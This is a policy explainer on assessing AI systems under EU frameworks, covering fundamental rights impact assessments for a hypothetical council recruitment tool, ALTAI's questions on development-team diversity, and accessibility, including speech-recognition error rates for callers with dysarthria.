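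**How likely is the harm?** The council writes 100 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a two-year break. The application with the break ranks lower in 70 pairs, so the council rates probability as high. It rates exposure as medium, because 200 of the 1,000 women had a long break. This rating depends heavily on how the council defines the group. If it had counted only women with long breaks, exposure would be very high, because the harm could reach all of them.

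**How severe would it be?** An applicant could lose an interview and possibly a job, so gravity is high. The effort needed to reverse the harm is also high, because applicants don't know that the tool marked them down, and by the time one finds out, somebody else probably has the job.

Some interference with rights is lawful, which is why Mantelero includes a balancing test. Under the Charter, a limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Saving recruiters' time is a legitimate aim, but the tool can rank applications without reading employment dates, so the disadvantage caused by using them isn't necessary. Using them might be justified for a medical post that required recent practice.

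In response, the council has the software company remove employment dates from the information the tool reads. It tells applicants about the ranking and lets them ask a recruiter to reread their application. Then it repeats the test and rates everything again.

| Rating | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: the application with a break ranked lower in 70 of 100 pairs | Low: it ranked lower in 9 pairs and higher in 8 |
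| Exposure | Medium: 200 of 1,000 women had a long break | Low: 30 of 1,000 still mentioned a long break in their letter |
| Likelihood | High | Low |
| Gravity | High: loss of an interview and possibly a job | High: no change |
| Effort | High: applicants didn't know about the ranking | Medium: applicants can ask for a second reading |
| Severity | High | High |
| Overall rating for this right | High | Medium |

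To combine two ratings, the council takes the level midway between them and rounds up. This rule is a simplification for the example, and a different rule could change the result. The council should choose its rule before it sees the ratings, or it may be tempted to pick one that makes the tool acceptable.

The changes made the harm less likely but hardly less severe, because an applicant who is wrongly rejected still misses the interview. Somebody at the council has to decide whether a medium rating is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision, since the method doesn't settle it. The council also has to look at the other rights again, because a measure that protects one group may hurt another. For example, without employment dates, the tool may give less credit for long experience, which could disadvantage older applicants.

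The answers to ALTAI's sample questions would have been the same before and after the changes. Both times, the tool could discriminate, and the council had processes to test for discrimination and correct it. Readers would not learn from them that the tool used to mark down career breaks in most of the test pairs and no longer did.

### What does the AI Act require?

Article 27 of the AI Act makes the fundamental rights impact assessment a legal duty, but only for some deployers of high-risk systems. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reprints the current text. The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system for a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education or public benefits. It doesn't apply to critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, although that is also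 on the list. Banks, insurers and other deployers must also make an assessment if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

The city council in the example would therefore have to assess the recruitment tool, but a private supermarket chain using the same version would not, even if it used the tool to reject ten times as many applicants.

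The assessment must contain six things:

1. a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider supplies;
5. how the deployer will put human oversight into practice;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

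The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system and update it when any of these elements changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks that products comply with the Act, whereas a completed ALTAI can stay internal.

Many of these deployers already have to make a data protection impact assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) describes the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. Under the text that RGPD reprints, a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the new one. This saves work where the two overlap, but it may also encourage deployers to write mostly about privacy because they have already done that part.

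The table compares ALTAI's sample questions and Article 27 with Mantelero's method.

| Element | ALTAI's sample questions | Mantelero's method | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | People with listed characteristics; children | The team identifies them for each use | Required |
| Likelihood | Not covered | Probability and exposure | Part of the Act's definition of risk, with no scale |
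| Severity | Not covered | Gravity and effort | Part of the Act's definition of risk, with no scale |
| Proportionality | Only for personal data | Balancing test | Not listed |
| Response to the risk | Processes or safeguards, except for expression and assembly | Measures to prevent or reduce harm, then a second rating | Human oversight, and measures for when harm occurs |

Article 27 is more specific than ALTAI about the circumstances of use, though it is weak on how to respond to risk. A deployer must describe what it will do if harm occurs, but the six required elements don't include changing the system beforehand or deciding not to use it.

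*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for more transparency and the participation of affected people. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, welcomed the duty but asked the European Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire and publish guidance with it.

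Article 27 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to apply the Act, to supply that questionnaire as a template that makes the assessment simpler for deployers. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the article's six elements and comes with a notice explaining who has to make the assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to try the template on one of their own systems had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer.

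As of 5 December 2026, the template is still a draft. The duty was due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. The European Commission also plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

Mantelero argues that a questionnaire is not enough for an assessment, because someone still has to analyse the risks and choose measures. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases. It includes a questionnaire of its own but also warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. The city council, for example, could have filled in all six elements without writing the 100 pairs of applications, and would then have missed the problem with career breaks.

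### What do organisations do in practice?

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions and helped with the draft template, has interviewed people who build and use AI. FRA's *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a chapter of a 2020 report, covers what companies and public bodies did about rights when ALTAI appeared. Most tested their systems before use, but mainly for technical performance and compliance with data protection law. They seldom looked at other rights.

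Five years later, the agency studied high-risk systems, interviewing providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (FRA, 2025). Many people working in the field, it found, still did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically, although ALTAI's sample questions had been available for five years and data protection assessments for longer.

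According to *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026), the study covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. In these fields, people can lose a school place, a job, asylum, their liberty or the money they live on. ALTAI's sample questions cover discrimination and privacy in all five fields, but none mentions these losses. An organisation in one of these fields without its own expertise would need more help than the questions provide.

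Both studies rely on interviews, so they can show what kinds of practice exist but not how common each one is across Europe. Interviewees may also describe their employer's work too favourably, in which case actual practice would be worse than the studies suggest. The agency also takes a position in this debate, arguing in FRA (2025) that assessing rights leads to better-performing technology and that organisations should start preparing for the Act's high-risk rules whatever happens to the timetable. The interviews support the claim that organisations need guidance, but testing whether assessments also improve the technology would require comparing systems whose makers did them with systems whose makers did not.

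## What does it ask about the people who build the system?

ALTAI gives different advice about the people who fill in the list, the people who build the system, and the people the builders consult. A company that reports using "a diverse team" could mean any of these groups. For example, lawyers, engineers and managers can fill in the list together for a product that a small group of very similar people built without talking to users.

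### Assessors, builders and the people they consult

The advice on who should fill in the list is mainly about expertise. The instructions from the High-Level Expert Group on AI name several professions, described earlier, and suggest outside counsel for a team that doesn't know how to address a question. They don't mention the assessors' sex, age or ethnic origin. Borg and colleagues followed this advice closely when they assessed their pedestrian-braking system. Two of them drafted the answers, two others revised the draft with them and added an ethical perspective, and four more checked the result from the industry's point of view. The group's fields included economics, ethics, car engineering and software testing.

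One of ALTAI's 69 main questions is about training the people who build the system to notice bias. A follow-up question covers whether the organisation assessed if the team building the system "engaged with the possible target end-users and/or subjects". Subjects are people the system affects, even if they never use it, such as job applicants ranked by a recruitment tool. The follow-up question is easy to miss because it comes under accessibility and universal design.

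Questions about consulting or hearing from people outside the team appear under several headings.

| Subsection | Who takes part | In what |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of unfair bias | Affected communities, such as representatives of older or disabled people | Choosing a definition of fairness |
| Accessibility and universal design | People who need assistive technology | Planning and development |
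| Stakeholder participation | "the widest range of possible stakeholders" | Design and development |
| Impact on work and skills | Workers and their representatives, such as trade unions and works councils | Preparing to introduce the system at their workplace |
| Risk management | Suppliers, users, subjects, distributors and workers | Reporting weaknesses, risks and bias |

The broadest question is also the easiest to satisfy, because the organisation need only have considered "a mechanism" for participation. The question about workers is stricter because it covers whether the employer informed and consulted them before introducing the system, and a trade union would know whether that happened.

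### How did the question about the team change?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote three versions of its question about the team. The first appeared in its draft guidelines of December 2018. The pilot version, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reprints, followed in April 2019.

| Version | Question about the team | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2018 | Did the organisation consider a diversity and inclusiveness policy for recruiting and keeping staff who work on AI? | Accountability |
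| Pilot list, April 2019 | Did it assess whether the team "is representative of your target user audience"? Is the team also "representative of the wider population"? | Accessibility and universal design |
| ALTAI, July 2020 | Did it assess whether the team "engaged with the possible target end-users and/or subjects"? | Accessibility and universal design |

The draft was about hiring, the pilot list about who was on the team, and ALTAI is about whom the team talked to. Between the pilot and the final version, "is representative of" became "engaged with", and the comparison with the wider population disappeared. A separate pilot question, on whether the organisation had feedback from teams or groups with different backgrounds and experiences, also disappeared. But the final wording explicitly includes subjects. The pilot question named users and, as part of the wider population, groups who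 might be "tangentially" affected, a word that fits job applicants poorly because a hiring system affects them directly.

The question on stakeholder participation also changed. The pilot version covered the participation of "different stakeholders" in a system's development and use, while the final version covers the widest possible range of stakeholders in its design and development. The question no longer covers use, although its introductory text still recommends regular feedback after deployment. The pilot question about workers moved to the subsection on work and skills, and its wording changed from "involving" workers to "consulting with" them.

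In its summary of the changes after the pilot, the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not explain why it rewrote the question about the team. Allied for Startups (2019), a lobby group for young technology companies, said in its feedback that four questions needed more explanation, but the team question was not one of them.

In its 2018 draft, the group called it critical that the people who design, develop, test and maintain AI systems reflect the diversity of users and of society, including in gender, culture, age, professional background and skills. ALTAI's glossary keeps part of this idea by recommending a mix of genders, ages and backgrounds for an AI ethics review board.

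The change makes it easier to answer yes. Suppose the company with the recruitment tool has eight developers, all under 40 and none disabled. It would have had to answer no to the pilot question about the wider population. Under the final wording, it can answer yes after interviewing a few recruiters, even if it never speaks to an applicant, because "and/or" lets it choose between the two groups. Strictly, it could also answer yes if it had checked and found that the team had engaged with nobody, since the question is whether it made the assessment.

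### Does a team's make-up affect which harms it notices?

Developers choose which data to collect, which mistakes to treat as serious and which groups to test separately. The argument for diverse teams is that people make these choices partly from experience. A developer who has returned from long parental leave is more likely than her colleagues to ask what a recruitment tool does with a gap in a CV. Her experience helps applicants only if she recognises the problem and feels able to raise it, and her colleagues act on it.

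Many practitioners believe that diverse teams catch more problems. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals from four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. They identified six roles for diversity, including spotting bias from more perspectives and bringing empathy to the work. But they chose projects whose staff were available and had the company's permission to talk, and they asked what role diversity plays, which seems to assume that it plays one. Interviews also can't show how many problems each team caught or missed. The paper cites earlier research in which mixed teams often solved problems better but also had misunderstandings and conflicts that could slow their decisions.

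Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) said that homogeneous teams were less likely to question the assumptions in their data and requirements. One participant made the more limited claim that, in computer vision, understanding the needs of groups missing from the team takes much more effort and money later. If that is right, a homogeneous team can still make up for what it lacks by consulting people, but doing so will take more work and money.

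In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to make language models produce harmful content about people like themselves. People from these universities are often stereotyped as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants used their own experience of discrimination to devise strategies for finding bias. Because all of them belonged to the stereotyped group, the study can't show what outsiders would have missed. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

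None of the 20 had to join a development team to do this, which supports ALTAI's change from representation to engagement. Some companies already work this way. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), practitioners said they brought in users partly to overcome their own teams' blind spots. One team held focus groups with people who had encountered harmful bias in its language products. Consultation doesn't always produce a clear answer, though. Another practitioner described a recommendation system whose users disagreed about how diverse the recommendations should be.

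Participants in Kim and colleagues' study who looked for bias against their own group reported stress and negative thoughts about that group, but also a greater sense of agency. The researchers had screened out seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma. The burden may be less visible inside companies. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research in which responsible-AI work often fell to marginalised employees, who did it as volunteers and seldom advanced their careers by it. A company that relies on its one disabled developer to find every barrier in its products is giving that person extra, unpaid work.

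### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most direct test of whether the programmer's identity matters is a field experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers.

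Each engineer applied their finished program to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, and together the programs made 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure the errors. They also had the programs assess candidates who were identical except for their gender, much as the city council did with career breaks in the earlier example.

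The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data with a realistic flaw in who was included;
- training data without that flaw;
- the flawed data, with a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the flawed data and the reminder, with a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct the flaw.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and a third of that improvement came from their working harder. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs.

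They did find that averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy, because two men's programs tended to make similar mistakes, while a man's and a woman's errors were less alike. If two programs' errors average zero and have the same variance *V* (a measure of how widely they spread) and correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance *V*(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore achieves nothing when the errors are identical (*r* = 1) and halves the variance when they are uncorrelated (*r* = 0).

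Averaging doesn't remove an error that both programs share. If the training data lead a man's program and a woman's program each to underestimate female candidates by five points, the average is also five points too low. So diversity improved accuracy in this experiment but did little to reduce bias that came from the data. ALTAI's questions about whether the data are representative probably matter more for reducing that bias than any question about the team.

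The experiment leaves much of the argument for diverse teams untested. Each engineer worked alone, and the researchers calculated the "teams" afterwards as averages, so nobody could question a colleague's assumptions. The researchers also chose the task, so no engineer could object that it was the wrong thing to predict. Only about 5% of the participants, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference for those groups.

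The results also bear on ALTAI's question about training developers to notice bias. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given the paper didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A company can truthfully report that it trained its developers even if it doesn't know whether the training improved anything.

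### Can an organisation document who is on its team?

To answer the pilot question properly, a company would need information about its staff that it may have no right to collect. Under the GDPR, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data, and an employer needs a specific legal ground to record them. Explicit consent is one, but it is doubtful at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Age and sex are not special categories, but they are still personal data. A large company can run an anonymous survey and publish totals, but in a team of six, reporting that one member has a disability may be enough for every colleague to know who it is.

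Small teams also can't represent a population, however fairly they recruit. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the public and a company draws its developers at random. A team of five has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of including nobody from that group, and a team of 20 still has a 12% chance. There are many such groups, so almost every start-up would have to answer no. Allied for Startups, which had consulted 46 member associations, pointed out that a founder may also be the head of compliance, operations and human resources. It wanted questions that entrepreneurs can act on. A founder with four employees can arrange to talk to ten users next month, but can't do much about the team's make-up until there is money to hire someone.

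For open-source projects, the more basic difficulty is deciding who belongs to the team. Hundreds of people may have contributed code, some known to the maintainers only by username. The maintainers don't employ these contributors and have little reason to ask about their ethnic origin or health. Similarly, a company that builds on another firm's model can describe its own developers, but usually not the people who trained the model or labelled the data, whose choices may have affected the result more.

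Even a complete record of the team would reveal little about the product. A reader told that "three of our eight developers are women" can't know whether those three influenced the design. Given what Cowgill and colleagues found, the reader also can't infer that the tool treats women fairly.

A record of consultation is more useful and requires less private information. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, recommends documenting which relevant groups and organisations took part in development. The record should cover whether they received a description of the application, whether the developer compared alternative designs if possible, and whether it got the groups' opinions and assessed their arguments. The recruitment company could write that it met 12 members of an association for parents returning to work, that several asked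 about gaps in their CVs, and that it then tested the tool on career breaks and changed it. A reader can then see who was missing (older applicants, for example) and whether the meeting had any effect. The company still chooses whom to invite and what to write down, so the association should be able to check the account.

### Australia's tool and the AI Act

The Australian Government has an impact assessment tool for public bodies that plan to use AI. The tool's guidance on diversity, in *Human-centred values*, covers team composition, consultation and data together, and advises that the right choice of each depends on the system. It recommends input from people of different ethnicities, genders, ages, abilities and socio-economic status, and from ethicists, social scientists and specialists in the field where the system will work. Unlike ALTAI's final wording, the guidance addresses the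 make-up of the team, but it sets no standard like the pilot list's comparison with the wider population, so two agencies could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same team.

The guidance supports its advice with examples of AI systems that harmed particular groups. One is a cancer detection system that was biased towards lighter skin because its developers had not collected diverse enough images. This is primarily a fault in the data. A more diverse team might have noticed it sooner, but any team might have done the same by counting the images by skin tone.

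Article 95(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act brings back diverse development teams as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. It lists inclusive and diverse design among the topics such codes can cover, including by setting up inclusive and diverse development teams and promoting stakeholders' participation. A code could therefore cover both who is on the team, as the pilot list did, and whom the team consults, as ALTAI does. The article also calls for clear objectives and performance indicators. The obvious indicator for a diverse team is a headcount by group, but this is hard to collect lawfully and, on the evidence of Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, a poor guide to whether the product is biased. An indicator for participation could be the share of problems raised in consultation that the developer investigated and fixed, along with its reasons for not fixing the rest.

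## What does it ask about accessibility?

Developers can find out whether disabled people can use an AI system by consulting them. ALTAI also has items about the system itself, under "Accessibility and Universal Design" in its fifth requirement, *Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness*. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Klaus Höckner of an Austrian association for blind and partially sighted people, both members of the expert group, revised this requirement in depth.

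ALTAI's glossary defines accessibility as the extent to which people with the widest range of needs and abilities can use a product to achieve their goals. They may use it directly or with assistive technology, which is software or hardware that helps disabled people with everyday tasks. For example, a screen reader reads out the text and buttons on a screen to a blind person.

### The items and how they changed

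The table compares ALTAI's items with the pilot wording, as reprinted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*. It leaves out the follow-up question about the development team, which the previous section covered.

| Subject | ALTAI, July 2020 | Pilot list, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of abilities | The system "corresponds to the variety of preferences and abilities in society" | It "accommodates a wide range of individual preferences and abilities" |
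| Disabled users | People "with special needs or disabilities or those at risk of exclusion" can use the interface | The same people can use the system. "How was this designed into the system and how is it verified?" |
| Assistive technology (follow-up) | The interface, and information about the system, are "accessible and usable also to users of assistive technologies" | Information about the system is accessible to them |
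| Consultation (follow-up) | The organisation involved or consulted "end-users or subjects in need for assistive technology" during planning and development | It involved or consulted "this community" during development |
| Universal design | The organisation considered its principles at "every step of the planning and development process, if applicable" | No item |
| Effects on people | The organisation considered the impact on users and subjects, including groups who might be "disproportionately affected by the outcomes" and unfairness to their communities | It considered the impact on users, and people or groups "disproportionately affected by negative implications" |

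The item on the range of abilities is so broad that a team first has to decide which abilities matter for its product. For the electricity supplier's chatbot, they include seeing the screen, typing, and following a long written answer. The item on disabled users is more specific and concerns the interface, meaning the buttons, text boxes and menus a person uses to operate the system. People "at risk of exclusion" need not be disabled and could include a customer who has never used a chatbot.

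A screen reader can announce a button properly only if the developer has named it in the code. The follow-up question on assistive technology also covers information about the system, so a user manual made of scanned pages would be a problem even if the chatbot itself worked well. The reference to consultation during planning improves on the pilot wording, because a team that hears about a barrier before writing any code can avoid it with less work.

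Universal design means designing a product so that as many people as possible can use it without special adaptation. According to *The 7 Principles of Universal Design*, a group at North Carolina State University drew up seven principles for it in the 1990s: equitable use, flexibility in use, simple and intuitive use, perceptible information, tolerance for error, low physical effort, and enough size and space for approach and use. The chatbot would show tolerance for error if it asked customers to confirm before cancelling their contracts.

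The pilot list had no item on the seven principles of universal design, but its first item used almost the same words as *Universal Design Principles* uses to describe one of them, flexibility in use. The final list covers all seven, though the words "if applicable" let a team decide that they don't apply.

Two of the changes made the list weaker. The pilot question on disabled users covered the whole system and had the organisation explain how it had verified its answer. The final question covers only the interface and doesn't mention verification. As with the question about the development team, a company can now answer yes whatever its assessment found.

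### When the interface works and the system doesn't

*Enhancing Healthcare for People with Disabilities Through Artificial Intelligence* includes an interview with a person in Riyadh with a visual impairment, whose AI navigation tool produced personalised routes. The tool's interface didn't work with the participant's screen reader, so somebody else had to interpret the directions.

Conversely, a voice assistant can have perfectly labelled buttons and still misunderstand most of what a person with a speech disability says to it. Making the buttons larger or renaming them won't help, because the fault is in the model.

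AI systems can affect disabled people who never use the interface. *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (Noori, 2025), a guide from the European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella group for disability organisations, gives the example of software that scores how negative a sentence is. In a 2021 study, "My neighbour is a blind person" scored -0.50 and the same sentence with "mentally handicapped" scored -0.10. A hate speech filter that removed everything below -0.30 would delete the neutral sentence and keep the more offensive one. A blind person's post could disappear even if the website worked perfectly with a screen reader. In a set of slides, Noori (2025) also mentions exam software that treats behaviour common among disabled people as a sign of cheating.

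ALTAI's glossary definition of accessibility covers both the navigation tool and the voice assistant, because users cannot achieve their goal with either. The item on disabled users covers only the navigation tool, so a team that reads only that item could wrongly conclude that its voice assistant is accessible.

### An example: speech recognition

Suppose the electricity supplier adds a phone line where customers speak to the chatbot, and a speech recognition model turns their words into text for it. Some callers have dysarthria, a speech disorder that can follow a stroke or come with cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. It affects about 170 people in every 100,000.

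The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the person said. If a caller says "my electricity bill is too high" and the system writes "my electricity pill is high", it has replaced one word and dropped another. The rate is 2 divided by 6, or 33%.

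Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Four were conventional speech recognisers, and four were general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that accept audio. None had been trained on the individual speakers. The best services had error rates of about 1 to 2% for mild dysarthria, which approaches the usual benchmarks for typical speech, but every service had an error rate above 51% for severe dysarthria.

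The exact percentages could be quite different for other people, since there were only eight speakers and only two of them had mild dysarthria. The recordings came from head-worn microphones, which pick up little background noise, so results over a telephone line would probably be worse. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may be better, but *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) still describes speech recognition as impractical for everyday use by people with moderate to severe speech disabilities.

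An overall accuracy figure would almost completely hide the problem. If the supplier's system had an error rate of 4% for most callers and 60% for the 0.17% with dysarthria, and everyone spoke equally often, the overall error rate would be about 4.1%. The supplier would have to test callers with dysarthria separately to notice the problem.

Even a separate error rate doesn't show whether callers got what they needed. Alsayegh and Masood point out that writing "medication" for "medicine" counts as one error, just like writing "medication" for "celebration". They also scored how much of the meaning survived. These scores mostly followed the word error rate, but they showed that some badly transcribed sentences kept part of their meaning.

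Some of the errors are fairly easy to reduce. OpenAI's models sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric speech in the wrong language, and an instruction to transcribe word for word lowered GPT-4o's error rate on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%. The same kind of instruction did not consistently help Google's models and sometimes made them worse, including on milder speech. A developer who changes the instruction to help one group therefore needs to test the other groups again.

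Adapting the model to dysarthric speech helps more. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, reduced the average error rate from 71% to 32% by retraining the part of a model that processes sound. But adapting a model to one person requires recordings of that person, which Alsayegh and Masood note are often impractical or burdensome to collect. Recording dozens of phrases might be worthwhile for someone who controls their home by voice every day, but few people would do it to ask about one electricity bill.

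### Which items catch which failure?

Several items that apply to the telephone line come from other parts of ALTAI. For example, the bias question on representative data has a follow-up about tests for "specific target groups or problematic use cases", and the question about reporting instances of bias also covers poor performance.

| Failure | Items that could catch it | Evidence that would reveal it |
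|---|---|---|
| A screen reader can't announce the chatbot's "send" button | Disabled users; assistive technology | A check of the code and a trial with a screen reader |
| The telephone line misunderstands callers with dysarthria | Range of abilities; effects on people; the items on accuracy and bias | Error rates by severity, and tasks that callers complete |
| Customers can contact the supplier only by voice | Range of abilities; universal design | A review of the ways to do each task |
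| Exam software flags a disabled student's movements as cheating | Effects on people; the items on bias; the sample question on discrimination | Rates of false accusations for disabled and other students |

The question about effects on people matters here because it includes subjects, such as the student who didn't choose the exam software and may hardly touch it. But "did you take the impact into account" is one of the vaguest questions in the list, and a team could easily answer it without thinking of disability.

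### How can a developer support its answers?

Developers can rely on established standards for the interface. The main European one is EN 301 549, which sets accessibility requirements for digital products and services. Its requirements for websites come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. WCAG includes testable criteria, such as whether a person can operate the page with a keyboard alone and whether ordinary text has a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background.

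Massachusetts has applied the same approach to AI in *AI product and software procurement*. A chat interface needs a heading that describes its purpose, a labelled box for questions, a button with a text label, instructions for keyboard shortcuts, and an area where the answers appear. The guidance advises developers to avoid dragging and other complex gestures where they can.

Software can do some of this checking. The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested the ALTAI tool's website with WAVE, an automated accessibility checker. Such a program can find a button with no label, but it can't determine whether a label makes sense to someone who hears it without seeing the page. Developers need disabled testers for that, and ALTAI's follow-up question on consultation is a reason to invite them before the product is finished.

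EN 301 549 also contains general statements about what users need. A Canadian government procurement form that reproduces them (CanadaBuys, 2022) describes them as explanatory and "non-testable". One of the statements is that a product with visual controls should offer at least one way of using it that doesn't require sight. Another is that there should be a similar alternative for people who can't speak or have limited speech.

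The supplier could therefore meet the statement on speech by offering a text chat alongside its telephone line, however badly the line recognizes the speech of callers with dysarthria. The chat is a reasonable solution for callers who can type. But cerebral palsy often affects both speech and movement, and for many people with motor impairments, speech is the best or only way to operate a device. A person who has trouble with both speaking and typing may be unable to use either service, and a team that checks the statements one at a time could miss this.

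The standards cover the form of an AI system's output. If a chatbot answers with a table on a web page, the table needs proper headings so that a screen reader can interpret it. This is harder to guarantee than on an ordinary page, because the chatbot writes a new answer each time and a test covers only the answers given during that test. The standards don't cover how often a speech model misrecognizes speech, or whether a system treats disabled people fairly. WCAG requires a text alternative for an image, but no automated check can determine whether an AI-written description of a medicine packet gives the right dose.

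*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no established metrics for universal design. ALTAI's footnotes refer instead to standards, and a developer could also use EN 17161, a European standard for including accessibility throughout the design of products and services. The standard fits ALTAI's wording about "every step" well, but following it is evidence only of a process.

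Others have begun to address the gap on performance. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) supports a call for standards on how developers assess algorithms for errors that affect accessibility. While working on a standard, Accessibility Standards Canada (2024) issued a technical guide that covers both access to AI systems and "equitable treatment" by them.

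In the meantime, the supplier could design its own test. It might invite eight callers with mild dysarthria, eight with moderate and eight with severe, and ask them to report a meter reading and dispute a bill. It would record how many callers in each group completed each task, how many needed a human, and what it changed afterwards. Twenty-four people are too few to give precise error rates, but if seven of the eight callers with severe dysarthria fail to report a meter reading, the supplier has learned enough to act.

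### What does the AI Act require?

Article 16(l) of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that those systems meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two earlier directives. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act of 2019 covers a list of products and services, mostly for consumers, such as smartphones, ticket machines, banking and online shops.

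A recruitment tool that only private employers use would normally fall outside both directives, so Article 16(l) would add nothing for it if the article only repeated existing duties. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its *EU AI Act*, reads the article as doing more than that, and *Recital 80* of the Act supports this reading. The recital calls providers' full compliance with accessibility requirements essential, and it extends universal design to everyone who uses AI or whom AI could affect. Noori also reads the article as covering all high-risk systems, and expects that developers could use EN 301 549 and EN 17161 to show that they comply.

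On this reading, the recruitment tool would have to be usable for a blind recruiter. A blind applicant whom the tool unfairly ranks low would rely mainly on other parts of the Act. The European Commission mentions two of them in *Including persons with disabilities in the development of new technologies and AI* (2025): providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to the rights of disabled people and examine their training data for bias.

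For systems that are not high-risk, the AI Act leaves accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct. Under Article 95(2)(e), these codes can cover assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people, including harm from poor accessibility for disabled people. The supplier's telephone line would probably come under this article, so the supplier could choose whether to adopt a code.

### What do disability organisations say is missing?

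The European Disability Forum (EDF) has argued since before the AI Act's adoption that accessibility should be mandatory for all AI. The Commission's first draft did not require this even for high-risk systems. EDF's *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), written with the support of Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, objected that the draft left accessibility to voluntary codes. The final Act makes accessibility mandatory only for high-risk systems, which EDF's *AI Act agreement* calls a "partial victory".

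The remaining dispute is about how the Act sorts systems by risk. The European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that a system with a medium or low risk for most people can become high-risk for disabled people if they can't use it. Smart-home controls are one of its examples. If a heating app fails, most people can walk to the thermostat, but someone who can't reach it may be left in a cold house. Noori adds that many of the tools disabled people rely on most, including voice-controlled devices and programs that describe images, fall into the low-risk or general-purpose categories.

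*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) calls the Act's accessibility requirements minimal and criticizes it for presenting disability narrowly, as a "vulnerability". The paper prefers the social model of disability, in which poor design can itself disable people. On that view, if a person with dysarthria can't use the supplier's telephone line, the problem is the line's design.

The European Commission has not accepted the case for a general duty. When the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, raised similar concerns, the Commission replied that recruitment systems and several systems for public benefits already count as high-risk. It also said that products and services covered by the European Accessibility Act must meet that law's requirements "including when using AI systems".

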